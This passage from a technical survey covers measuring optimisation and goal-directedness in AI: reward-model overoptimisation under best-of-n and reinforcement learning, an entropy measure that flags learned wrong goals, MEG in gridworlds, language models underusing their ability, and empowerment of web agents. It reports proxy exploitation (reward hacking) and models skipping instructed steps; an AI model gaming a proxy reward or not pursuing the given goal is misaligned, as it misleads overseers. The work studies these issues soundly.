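A model can change in ways that have nothing to do with the reward. Suppose training makes it start every answer with the same greeting, and the reward model ignores greetings. This increases the divergence from the starting model without raising the score. In general, the divergence between two distributions of answers is at least as large as the divergence between the distributions of their scores. The two divergences are equal for best-of-n, because it changes an answer's probability only according to the rank of its score.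 Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee this equality. It changes the model in many small steps, each starting from the result of the last, and Gao and colleagues found that the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

The proxy's score was a better common scale than divergence. The two methods looked much more alike when the gold score was plotted against the proxy's score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. But a proxy score's units are specific to one reward model, so the scale can't be used for another.

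In the settings OpenAI had studied by 2022, such as summarising text, reinforcement learning could typically move a model around 10 nats from its starting point before true quality began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 answers to each prompt to move that far, which limits its use.

During training, developers often reduce the reward by a penalty for KL divergence from the starting model. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy's score but not the gold score, though they warned that other training settings might change this result.

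Models that are equally far from their starting point can also perform differently. *CriticHack* (2026) trained robot controllers on several rewards, using a method that moved them all away from their starting point at a similar rate. They finished at similar distances, and distance did not explain why some performed better than others.

### Newer curves

Some methods train a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods when the quantity measured was, instead of the gold score, the share of answers that GPT-4 preferred. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

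*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that, as n grows under best-of-n, the average true reward must rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Because it turns at most once, a developer who can measure true quality on a sample of answers can search for the single best n. The paper also proposes drawing a random number of answers, equal to one plus a number from a Poisson distribution. If the proxy's scores are spread evenly, the resulting divergence from the starting model is within 0.007 nats of the smallest that could produce the same average score.

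*Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* bounds the divergence from the starting model for a version of best-of-n that picks among the n answers at random, favouring those with high scores. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) shows that ordinary best-of-n has the best possible win rate if n is well chosen, but can exploit the proxy's errors if n is too large. It offers a modified version that does not get worse as n increases.

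The square root in these curves has a simple explanation. If the starting model's scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then no method with a divergence of K nats can raise the average score by more than

σ × √(2K)

Best-of-16 has a divergence of 1.84 nats, which limits its gain to 1.92 standard deviations. Its actual gain is 1.77, close to the limit. A trained model may fall far short of the limit for its divergence. Doubling the limit takes four times the divergence.

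Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived this limit and a second one that depends on how much the reward model has learned. With M human comparisons to learn from, the gain in true quality grows roughly like

√(the smaller of ln M and K)

Once the divergence exceeds about ln M, further optimisation brings no more gain and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. The gain grows very slowly with more data. If it were exactly proportional to √(ln M), increasing M from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%.

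To test this, Aouad and colleagues repeated the 2022 design with newer models. They trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter reward model, then used best-of-n to choose among up to 8,192 answers per prompt. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, and ln M explained 99.0%. The square root fitted significantly better for the larger proxies, but slightly worse for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. The results are strong evidence that the benefit of more data grows very slowly, and weaker evidence for the exact formula. They don't show whether reinforcement learning follows the same law, because the experiments only selected among a fixed model's answers.

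Aouad and colleagues still plotted best-of-n against ln n − (n − 1)/n. This matters little for the effect of data, because they took the highest gain over all values of n.

### The least divergence a success rate requires

Many newer rewards are simply pass or fail, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. If the starting model passes with probability p and the trained model with probability q, the divergence must be at least

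q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

A model reaches this minimum if it makes every passing answer q/p times as likely as before and every failing answer (1 − q)/(1 − p) times as likely. Raising a pass rate from 20% to 80% takes at least 0.83 nats, or 1.2 bits. If a trained model with these pass rates were 10 nats from the starting model, more than nine of them would come from changes that weren't needed to raise the pass rate.

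If the trained model always passes, the formula simplifies to ln(1/p), the optimisation power of a pass. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that as the KL penalty in reinforcement learning shrinks towards zero, the ideal trained model approaches the starting model with all its wrong answers removed and the right ones in their old proportions. But a model that gives the same correct answer every time earns the same reward. Suppose the starting model has eight equally likely answers, four of them correct. A model that keeps all four in equal proportions is 1 bit from the starting model, while one that always gives the same correct answer is 3 bits away, though both always pass.

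### Steering a number sequence

Such extra bits might also be a sign that a model has learned the wrong goal. Bostock, an independent researcher, tested this in 2024 with transformers of 18,000 to 402,000 parameters, tiny compared with most language models. Their environment was a sequence of numbers with only eight possible outcomes at the steps that counted, so he could measure the whole distribution of outcomes.

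The models first learned to predict a sequence of numbers. A fixed rule produced 98% of the numbers, each from the 16 before it, and the other 2% were random. The models then chose every second number, while the rule produced the numbers in between. A choice succeeded if the rule's next number fell in a target set. Bostock used three target sets, containing two, four and six of the eight possible numbers, and trained five models of each size. Training reinforced only the successful choices, because learning from failures as well made the models worse at everything. All the groups did much better than chance, and larger models did better than smaller ones.

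To measure optimisation, Bostock compared two entropies. He first let a model respond to each of 200 sequences and recorded the numbers that the rule produced next. A model that steers well makes these numbers predictable, so their entropy is low. He then took the model's response to one sequence and attached it to all the others, as if the model had answered the wrong question, and recorded the next numbers again. He repeated this with the response to each sequence and averaged the entropies. The measure is

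entropy with shuffled responses − entropy with the model's own responses

The baseline is the shuffled version, in which the model's choices keep the same overall frequencies but no longer depend on what came before. If all eight numbers are equally likely in this baseline, the difference equals the KL divergence from it, and the pass/fail formula gives the lowest value that divergence can have.

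Take the target with six of the eight numbers. Random outcomes succeed 75% of the time. If a model succeeds 85% of the time, the formula gives

0.85 × ln(0.85/0.75) + 0.15 × ln(0.15/0.25) = 0.03 nats

But suppose the model produces only two outcomes, a success 85% of the time and a failure 15%. The entropy of its outcomes is 0.42 nats, compared with ln 8, or 2.08 nats, for eight equally likely numbers. The model therefore has 1.66 nats of optimisation, more than fifty times the minimum needed for its success rate.

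This excess can arise because training makes only some successes more likely, makes only some failures less likely, or even makes particular failures more likely. In each case, the model's behaviour is more specific than the target requires.

### What excess optimisation reveals

When Bostock scored the models on their own targets, most had about as much optimisation as their success rates implied. Some had less than the formula's minimum, which Bostock attributed to measurement error and to the assumption that shuffled responses make all eight numbers equally likely.

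He then scored the models on each other's targets. The two-number target was 0 and 4, and the four-number target was 0, 2, 4 and 6. Because the larger target includes both 0 and 4, models trained on the smaller target also did well on the larger one, and some beat models of similar size trained on the larger one. The success rate alone could not show that these models had been trained on a different target.

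A model that always gets 0 or 4, equally often, would score perfectly on the four-number target. That score requires only 1 bit of optimisation, but the model has 2 bits by the entropy measure. In Bostock's results, comparing the measured value with the one implied by the score separated models trained on a target from those trained on a different one, even when one target contained the other.

This excess can warn that a model has learned the wrong goal, but it doesn't identify the goal. The 1 extra bit shows that the model is too narrow for the four-number target, but not which numbers it prefers, though with only eight outcomes we can check directly. The excess may also be harmless. A language model that always gives the same correct answer has a large excess, which alone doesn't show that it learned the wrong goal. A wrong goal can also produce no excess if it favours the same outcomes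 as the right one in every situation tested.

The measure also does not distinguish success from failure. The model in the earlier example would still score 1.66 nats if it failed 85% of the time and succeeded 15%. The score can be negative when a model's responses make the future less predictable.

The shuffled baseline can also miss optimisation. A model that chose the same number every time would score zero, even if that number often led to success, because shuffling identical responses changes nothing. The KL divergence from the starting model would count this behaviour. Bostock suggested the starting model as an alternative baseline, along with a random choice or a "do nothing" response.

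He tried a second measure, the KL divergence between the results with the model's own responses and the results with shuffled ones. It is never negative, and the pass/fail formula gives its minimum from the two success rates without assuming that all numbers are equally likely. But it was worse at separating models with different targets.

Finally, Bostock had the models estimate their own optimisation from their predictions of the next number instead of the rule. Models trained on the six-number target were roughly right, but those with narrower targets underestimated how much they were steering. He suspected that this was a side effect of continuing to train the models on sequences they had steered, which was done to keep their predictions accurate. The more strongly a model steered, the more one-sided those sequences became, so it may have learned to predict the rewarded numbers whatever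 it did.

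## Gridworld policies: how well a goal predicts behaviour

Gridworlds are simple enough that researchers can work out the best move from every square, so researchers often use them to test whether an agent is pursuing a goal. One approach measures how much better we can predict the agent's moves by assuming it has a particular goal than by guessing. If assuming that a mouse wants cheese improves our predictions, that is evidence that it does.

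The idea goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that we may ascribe beliefs and goals to a system when this helps us predict what it does. He called this the intentional stance.

### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses Dennett's idea to calculate the probability that a system is an agent rather than a device, given its behaviour. A device reacts to its inputs by fixed rules, while an agent chooses actions that serve a goal. A falling stone is easier to predict from physics than from a wish to reach the ground. AlphaGo's network without search is easier to describe as an agent, because "it wants to win at Go" is much shorter than a list of its weights. A thermostat is a borderline case because both descriptions are about equally simple.

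In their gridworld, an object moved in four directions among walls and four coloured balloons. The device model predicted each move from the previous move and the kind of square in front of the object. The agent model assumed that the object was heading for one of the balloons and sometimes made mistakes. If A and D are the probabilities that the agent model and the device model give to the observed moves, and both explanations start out equally likely, then

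P(agent) = A ÷ (A + D)

An object that went straight to a balloon had a surprise of 11.3 nats under the agent model and 18.2 under the device model, which makes "agent" about 940 times as likely as "device". An object that ran in circles for 25 steps was classified as a device, with a surprise of 18.0 nats under the device model and 37.5 under the agent model. An object that took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away was still classified as an agent.

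Another object set off towards one balloon and then turned towards a different one. At first the device model explained this better, with a surprise of 64.5 nats against 92.1 under the agent model. Orseau and colleagues then allowed agents to change goals occasionally, and the surprise under the agent model fell to 30.3 nats.

For 100 random moves, the method gave a 92% probability that they came from a device. But the surprise was 141.6 nats under the device model and 144.1 under the agent model, compared with 138.6 for assigning equal probability to all four directions. The method only compares the two models, so it can give one a high probability even when both predict worse than uniform guessing.

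### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, made guessing the baseline. They call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG.

A goal alone doesn't predict behaviour, because an agent may pursue it well or badly. The method therefore covers every level of success:

1. Write the supposed goal as a utility function.
2. For each average utility that some policy could reach, find the most random policy that reaches it. This policy assumes nothing about the agent except how well it does at the goal.
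3. From all these policies, choose the one that best predicts the agent's observed actions, as measured by the average logarithm of the probabilities it gives them.
4. Subtract the score of a uniform guess among the available actions.

As a formula, this is

MEG = average of Σ [ln π(action) − ln(1 ÷ number of actions)]

where π is the best-predicting policy and the sum runs over all the agent's decisions.

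In a gridworld, the most random policies all have the Boltzmann form, in which better actions are exponentially more likely. The value of an action takes into account the random choices the policy will make later. The policies differ only in their rationality parameter β, so a program only has to find the β that best predicts the agent's behaviour. It raises β when the agent gets more utility than the policy and lowers it when the agent gets less. MacDermott and colleagues show that this search can't get stuck, because prediction quality has no local maxima below the global maximum.

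### A mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time

Suppose a mouse starts in the middle of a grid, with cheese on its left or right. It notices where the cheese is and moves towards it with probability 0.8. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1, and missing it −1. The Boltzmann policy moves towards the cheese with probability

e^β ÷ (e^β + e^(−β))

This equals 0.8 when β is ln 2. The average logarithm of the predicted probabilities is then

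0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

A uniform guess scores ln ½, or −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19 nats, or 0.28 bits. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese is perfectly predictable with an infinite β, so its MEG is 0.69 nats, or 1 bit.

The perfect mouse also has 1 bit of optimisation power if the baseline is a mouse that picks a direction at random. The two measures differ for less reliable mice. The 80% mouse averages 0.8 bits of optimisation power, because it scores 1 bit whenever it finds the cheese. A mouse that picks at random averages 0.5 bits, but its MEG is zero.

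### Three proved properties

MEG doesn't change when someone rescales the utility function or adds a constant to it. Doubling the utilities, so that the cheese is worth 2 and missing it −2, halves the best β and leaves the predicted behaviour the same. If β were fixed at 1, the average log-probability for the perfect mouse would be −0.13 on the original scale and −0.018 on the doubled one, so the mouse would look more goal-directed just because of the units. The best β does depend on the units, as does the similar parameter Regan fits to chess moves.

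MEG is also never below zero and never above the sum, over all decisions, of the logarithm of the number of available actions. With four directions, the limit is ln 4, or 1.39 nats, per move, which gives 13.9 nats for ten moves and 139 for a hundred. Larger problems allow higher scores because every decision is another chance for the goal to predict better than guessing. Bits in the Tower of Hanoi grow with the length of the solution for much the same reason.

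MEG is zero for any goal that the agent can't influence, because all policies then reach the same average utility and the most random of them is the uniform guess.

The proof of the first property allows multiplication by any number except zero, including −1, which turns the goal into its opposite. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese therefore scores 0.69 nats for the goal of getting it, the same as a mouse that always succeeds. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because MEG measures how unlikely it is that the agent's performance is an accident, and never finding the cheese is as unlikely as always finding it. They suggest making the score negative when an agent does worse than random. Without that change, a high MEG does not show that an agent is good at achieving the goal. For example, the mouse that runs away has zero optimisation power if we rank cheese above no cheese.

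### Results in CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner, the goal is in the top right corner, and a cliff runs along the top row between them. With probability 0.3, wind pushes the agent one square further up than its action would take it. The agent gets 10 points on the goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 anywhere else.

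The first experiment starts with the best policy and replaces some of its moves with random ones. The table gives MEG in nats, first for the actual reward and then for a search that is not given the goal.

| Share of random moves | Goal known | Goal unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 20% | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 90% | 0.008 | 0.09 |

Both scores fall towards zero, as they should. But the first column is very low from the start, given that a fully optimal policy scored 37.8 nats in the second experiment. A likely reason is that random moves next to the cliff greatly lower the agent's average reward. The most random policy with the same low reward would avoid the cliff and make many mistakes elsewhere that lose little reward, so it poorly predicts an agent that usually plays the best move. If this is right, MEG for a known goal depends heavily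 on where an agent makes its mistakes as well as on how many it makes.

In the second experiment, the policies were always optimal but the goal region grew from one square to four.

| Squares in the goal region | Goal known | Goal unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the known goal roughly halved, though it rose slightly at the last step. When more squares count as the goal, more policies do well, so knowing the goal narrows down the agent's moves less, and success is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it.

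### When the goal is unknown

Often nobody knows what goal a system might be pursuing. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender suspected of influencing its users' preferences in an unknown direction. MEG is then the highest score that any utility function in a chosen class achieves. For CliffWorld, they used a small neural network to assign a utility to each square, and trained it together with β to predict the agent's moves.

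This explains why the last column of the second table barely changes. The best policy heads for the nearest goal squares even when others would do. The network can assign high utility to just those squares, and few policies do well at such a narrow goal, so the policy appears strongly directed at a goal more specific than its reward. Bostock's number-sequence models showed the same kind of excess when he scored them on a broader target than the one they had learned.

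The search does not always find the best utility function, so its score is a lower bound. With one goal square, the score averaged 34.3 nats, below the 37.8 for the actual reward.

The search would be useless without some restriction on the goals, because any agent that always acts the same way in the same situation can be predicted perfectly by assuming it wants to take exactly the actions it takes. MacDermott and colleagues therefore allow only goals about chosen variables, such as which square the agent is on. They note that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would tell us little.

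However, researchers don't need to look far into the future to find evidence of a goal. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can affect next week's events only through tomorrow's, its MEG for tomorrow's events is at least as high as its MEG for next week's.

### Limits and objections

The most serious limit that MacDermott and colleagues name is the choice of variables. An agent that strongly pursues something outside the chosen variables may get a misleadingly low score. Describing the same variable more finely or more coarsely can also change the score. They therefore interpret MEG as the evidence of goals that a set of variables provides, and caution that a lack of evidence doesn't imply a lack of goals.

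MEG may also take too much computation in large environments. Measuring it requires running various policies in the environment, so recordings of an agent's behaviour aren't enough.

MEG is also limited to describing behaviour in the situations the agent meets. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they differ in their first move and so spend their time in different parts of the grid. An agent may also follow one goal in familiar situations because it happens to coincide with another, and the difference between the two goals appears only when the situation changes.

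Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, raise further objections to MEG. In a grid without cheese, a mouse searching for cheese looks the same as one wandering at random. MEG gives zero to both and to every other behaviour, so in their view all behaviours are equally goal-directed there. In a similar case, the cheese is a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. These cases are not very damaging if MEG measures evidence of goal-directedness, because behaviour in such grids provides none.

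Their objection about the precision of goals is stronger. A mouse that wants this piece of cheese, one that wants any cheese and one that only wants to stop being hungry all make the same moves in a grid with one piece of cheese. Experimenters could separate these goals by changing the food, but outside toy examples they can't list every variant.

Another problem arises if a second mouse competes for the cheese, because the best move for each mouse then depends on what the other will do. A mouse that moves away may be bluffing or may just have a poor sense of smell. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

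*Measuring Goal-Directedness* concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score only shows how well a formal model fits a system. That seems a fair description of the paper's own measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). Optimisation power also depends on a chosen preference ordering and baseline, but such numbers can still be useful when people state those choices. *Math for AI safety* (2026) says that precise definitions of goals and beliefs are still to come, and describes agency as a matter of degree.

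### How much of its ability a language model uses

MEG does not separate a weak agent that tries hard from a strong one that doesn't. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore define goal-directedness as the share of its own ability that a model uses towards the goal it has been given:

(actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of ability − random result)

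A score of 1 means the model does as well as its abilities allow, and a score of 0 means it does no better than random choice.

One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Suppose there are four blocks with heights of 6, 7, 8 and 9 cm. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the best tower is 17 cm. If a model measures well enough to find the best pair every time but its towers average 16.5 cm, it gains 1.5 cm over random choice out of a possible 2 cm, so it scores 0.75.

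Finding out what a model could do is the difficult part. In the tests, each measurement of a block had a random error of about 10%, and a model could measure any number of times. Everitt and colleagues first asked each model only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that makes errors of this size for every block and picks the two that seem tallest. They took the average result over 10,000 simulations as what the model should achieve if it fully used its ability.

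There were three other tasks. In the first, the model knew the blocks' heights and had to divide them into two towers as equal in height as possible. In the second, it also had to build the towers, while 20% of its actions were changed at random and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes interrupted it. In the third, it also had to measure the blocks.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in March and April 2025, using three to five blocks and 30 runs per setting. Most models did not use their full ability. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfall on the tasks that required measuring was so small that it may not be real. Their scores were already near the top of the scale, so these tasks would probably not distinguish between today's much stronger models.

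The models' main failure was taking too few measurements. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and wrote that it should probably take more measurements. It went ahead without taking them, and its towers were not the best possible.

The score also differed from task performance. No model built the towers perfectly when interrupted, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as well as expected from their separate abilities. GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored lower because they did no better than the others on the full task, despite being almost perfect at building a requested arrangement when that was all they had to do.

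The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The ranking was similar, with some exceptions, when Everitt and colleagues measured how persistently a model rebuilt a tower that kept falling. This suggests the score reflects a fairly stable property of a model, at least for tasks with blocks. Encouragement had only a modest effect. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its two-block towers but did not bring it near its full ability, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made the towers worse.

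### Lack of effort or lack of skill?

A model could score low for reasons other than failing to use its ability. Models often do worse in long conversations, so Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the separate steps within one long conversation. The models generally still did better than on the whole task, so length did not fully explain the low scores.

Another possibility is that combining skills is itself a skill. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in language-model agents, finds that agents often fail a task even when they get most of its steps right. Everitt and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that the models nearly always knew how to approach the task, although in some tasks they needed a hint that the first arrangement might not be the best. The measurement counts are more convincing, since a model that measures a block repeatedly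 in one task can clearly do so in another. But developers may also have trained the models to be brief or to finish quickly, which would compete with the goal in the prompt.

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) separates ability from its use differently. Language-model agents were told to share information with each other, and sharing had no downside for the agent that shared. In one version, a program answered all requests for information, so an agent's result depended only on its own competence. In another, a program made the requests, so the result depended on whether the agents helped. Several models with poor overall results did almost perfectly in the first version but did not benefit from the second. They could do the task but did not help each other as instructed. A small reward for sharing improved their results. The objection about combining skills applies less to this test,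 because it doesn't have to predict the result of a large task from several small ones.

The share of ability used is very different from optimisation power. Four blocks give six possible pairs, so finding the tallest pair is worth log₂ 6, or 2.6 bits, and finding the second tallest is worth 1.6 bits. A model that measures poorly, and can do no better than the second-tallest pair, scores 1 if it finds that pair every time, but with only 1.6 bits. The earlier model, which could always find the tallest pair, would reach its average of 16.5 cm by finding the tallest half the time and the second tallest the other half. It scores 0.75 but averages 2.1 bits, so it steers more strongly towards tall towers despite using less of its ability. The share also depends on how many centimetres separate the towers, whereas optimisation power depends only on their order.

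### Looking inside an agent

A model may also fail because it has misread its surroundings. If it heads for the wrong square as a result, it looks less goal-directed than it is. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried to detect this by examining a model's internal activity as well as its moves.

OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B received a text map of a grid and had to reach a goal, one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open floors to mazes. In one set of results, the share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% on open floors to 66.6% in mazes.

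Arghal and colleagues then rotated or reflected the grids, or swapped the start and the goal. These changes did not make the grids harder, and none had a statistically significant effect. This is some evidence that the model was following the goal rather than merely favouring particular directions or layouts.

Keys had a larger effect. When the model needed a key to open a door, it got the key and reached the goal every time. When there was a key but no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. In a grid with two equally short routes, it took the one with the useless key 67% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress because of games described in its training data. A goal learned in training may thus compete with the one in the prompt.

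Small networks, called probes, were trained to identify each square of the map from the model's internal activity, to test how much information about the map that activity contained. The best type of probe was right about 70% of the time. Its average error in locating the agent and the goal was less than two squares, even on the largest grids, but it was much worse at finding walls.

Arghal and colleagues then worked out the best moves on this decoded map. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal there, and so were 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real map. They conclude that many mistakes came from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. The 57.9% is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because two of the four directions are often equally good on an open floor, so a wrong move has a fair chance of being right on a slightly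 wrong map. The model's moves also fitted the real map better than the decoded one, which suggests that the probe missed some of the model's information about the grid.

The decoded map's accuracy fell from 75% before the model reasoned about its move to 60% afterwards. The accuracy of reading the model's next move from its internal activity rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. The next five moves were easier to read before the reasoning, although a probe got all five right only 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guesses. The model may therefore replace a rough picture of the whole route with a more definite choice of the next step.

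*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) made an earlier attempt to detect goal-directedness from a network, without looking for a particular goal. It trained a classifier to distinguish language models that had received feedback on only a few words from those that had received it throughout. The classifier also worked on a second set of mathematics problems, but it measures goal-directedness only if sparse feedback makes models more goal-directed.

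A probe can also find information that the model does not use. Arghal and colleagues tested for this by replacing parts of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. The model's moves changed only when they replaced the activity in all layers at once, and only at certain positions in the text. Replacing the activity in a single layer, at the positions where the probes had decoded the map, did not change the moves, so it remains uncertain whether the model uses the decoded map to choose them.

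## Language-model agents: empowerment in games and web tasks

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can affect what the agent later observes. Unlike measures of goal-directedness, it doesn't require specifying a goal, or a class of possible goals, to compare with the agent's behaviour. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the idea in 2005. Researchers have recently begun to estimate a version of it for language-model agents, which act over many steps, for example by browsing websites.

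### The empowerment of a position

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, ask whether it is better to own a corkscrew or not. Most people would say yes even if they have no bottle to open, because it is good to have options. Empowerment counts options by treating the world as a communication channel, in which the agent's actions are the message sent and its later observations are the message received:

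empowerment = the maximum of I(actions; later observation)

Here I is mutual information, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions. Information theorists call this maximum the channel capacity. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) describes it as the largest number of bits that an agent's choice can broadcast into the future.

If every action always has the same result in a given situation, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can bring about. Suppose an agent on an open grid can move one square in any of four directions or stay put, and observes only its own location. After one step it can be on any of five squares, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits. The 25 possible sequences of two actions lead to only 13 squares, because different sequences can end on the same square, so its empowerment over two steps is log₂ 13, or 3.7 bits.

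Walls reduce empowerment. In five steps, the agent could reach 61 squares on an open grid, but in a maze that Klyubin and colleagues used, the number ranged from 11 (3.46 bits) to 46 (5.52 bits). Noise also reduces empowerment. Someone with two buttons, each of which reliably lights its own lamp, has 1 bit of empowerment. If each button lights the other lamp one time in ten, empowerment falls to 0.53 bits.

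*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that empowerment depends on the state, the environment and the available actions, not on the agent's policy. A grandmaster and a beginner in the same chess position have the same empowerment, so empowerment cannot measure how well either plays.

The score also depends on what the agent observes. Salge and colleagues describe a grid with a box that the agent can push. The agent's empowerment is higher near the box if it can see the box, but the box makes no difference if it can't, even though its actions have the same effects in both cases. The score also depends on the number of steps. Given 100 steps, an agent in the maze can reach all 100 squares from anywhere, so every position scores 6.6 bits and the measure no longer distinguishes good positions from bad ones.

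### What an agent's own actions convey

Effective empowerment is calculated from the agent's actual behaviour rather than the best possible way of choosing actions. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, define it as the information an action carries about a later state, given the current state, averaged over the states the agent visits. They pick the later state a random number of steps ahead, with nearer steps more likely.

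The open grid shows what this rewards. The table gives the information that an agent's first action carries about its position after two steps.

| Agent | Information |
|---|---|
| Always moves north | 0 bits |
| Picks both actions at random | 1.2 bits |
| Picks the first action at random and repeats it | 2.3 bits |

The first agent scores zero because its action is always known in advance. The third scores higher than the second because its first action also predicts its next one. A high score therefore requires actions that are both varied and consistent.

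Much of the variety in Song and colleagues' experiments comes from giving the agents many different goals. They did not include these goals in the input to the program that estimates empowerment. An agent that had a single goal and always made the same move in the same situation would score zero, however good it was at reaching that goal.

The hidden goals also make it harder to interpret a score as a measure of influence. Salge and colleagues require that the actions and the later observations have no common cause, but here the goal affects both. Suppose an agent presses one button whenever it is heading for page A and another whenever it is heading for page B, and neither button does anything. The presses would still add to the agent's effective empowerment, because they predict where it will end up.

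A low score is also ambiguous, because the agent may have few options or may not be using the ones it has. Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* that an estimate from an agent's current behaviour can fall far below the maximum.

### Estimating it from text

In a small game, one can count how often each action leads to each state. This fails for text, because "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" would count as different states. Song and colleagues therefore built a program called EELMA, which learns from recordings of an agent's observations and actions:

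1. A language model turns each observation and each action into a vector, which a small network compresses to 32 numbers.
2. One predictor sees the current observation and learns to pick out what the agent really observed later from among observations in other recordings.
3. A second predictor does the same but also sees the action.
4. Each predictor's score approximates the logarithm of how much likelier a future is than usual. The second score minus the first, averaged over the recordings, is the estimate.

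For example, if a page has a 10% chance of appearing later given the current page, and a 40% chance given the action as well, the difference is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. The predictors come from *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), which used them to train an assistant that moves blocks in a gridworld to help a person reach a goal.

With unlimited data and perfect training, the errors in the two scores would disappear, but in practice they remain and may not cancel. Each predictor on its own gives a lower bound on mutual information, but the difference between two lower bounds can be too high or too low.

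### Checks in two games

Song and colleagues tested EELMA on text versions of a 5 by 5 gridworld, played by GPT-4o-mini, and the four-disk Tower of Hanoi, played by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They compared EELMA's estimates with values they calculated by counting transitions between the games' true states, and the rank correlation was between 0.80 and 0.94.

The pattern also made sense. In the gridworld, the score was lowest when immovable boxes confined the agent to two squares, higher when there was a way out, and highest when it could move the boxes. In the Tower of Hanoi, it was higher when the disks were spread over several pegs. With all the disks on one peg, an action can have three results (two legal moves, or an illegal one that changes nothing), and otherwise it can have four. (These bits describe single actions, unlike those for whole solutions of the puzzle.)

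The averages were less accurate than the ranking. EELMA's estimate was 0.149 bits in the gridworld, where counting gave 0.134, and 0.223 bits in the Tower of Hanoi, where counting gave 0.295.

To test whether EELMA can cope with varied language, Song and colleagues had a language model reword every observation. The gridworld estimate hardly changed, at 0.155 bits, but the Tower of Hanoi estimate fell to 0.025 bits, less than a tenth of the counted value. They also report a typical error per state of only 0.127 bits in the reworded Tower of Hanoi, which is inconsistent with an average shortfall of 0.27 bits unless the two figures weight the states differently. The evidence that EELMA copes with rewording therefore comes mainly from the gridworld.

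Removing the instruction to reason in writing before each action cut the agents' estimated empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in a 4 by 4 gridworld, and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. Letting an agent see its previous three responses instead of none raised its Tower of Hanoi estimate from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits. Larger Qwen2.5 models had higher estimates than smaller ones, but size made no clear difference for Gemma 3 or Llama 3.2. Across these variations, agents with higher estimates generally also earned more discounted reward, which is smaller the longer a success takes.

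Song and colleagues also calculated the maximum empowerment in these games. As they added boxes or disks, the agents' effective empowerment fell further below the maximum, and their rewards fell too. This comparison makes a low score less ambiguous, because it shows that the agents were making less use of the options they had.

### Results on websites

WebArena is a set of tasks on working copies of websites, such as finding the price range of a certain printer in an online shop. Song and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B on four kinds of site. The table gives the estimated effective empowerment and success rate for each of the three OpenAI models.

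| Site | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
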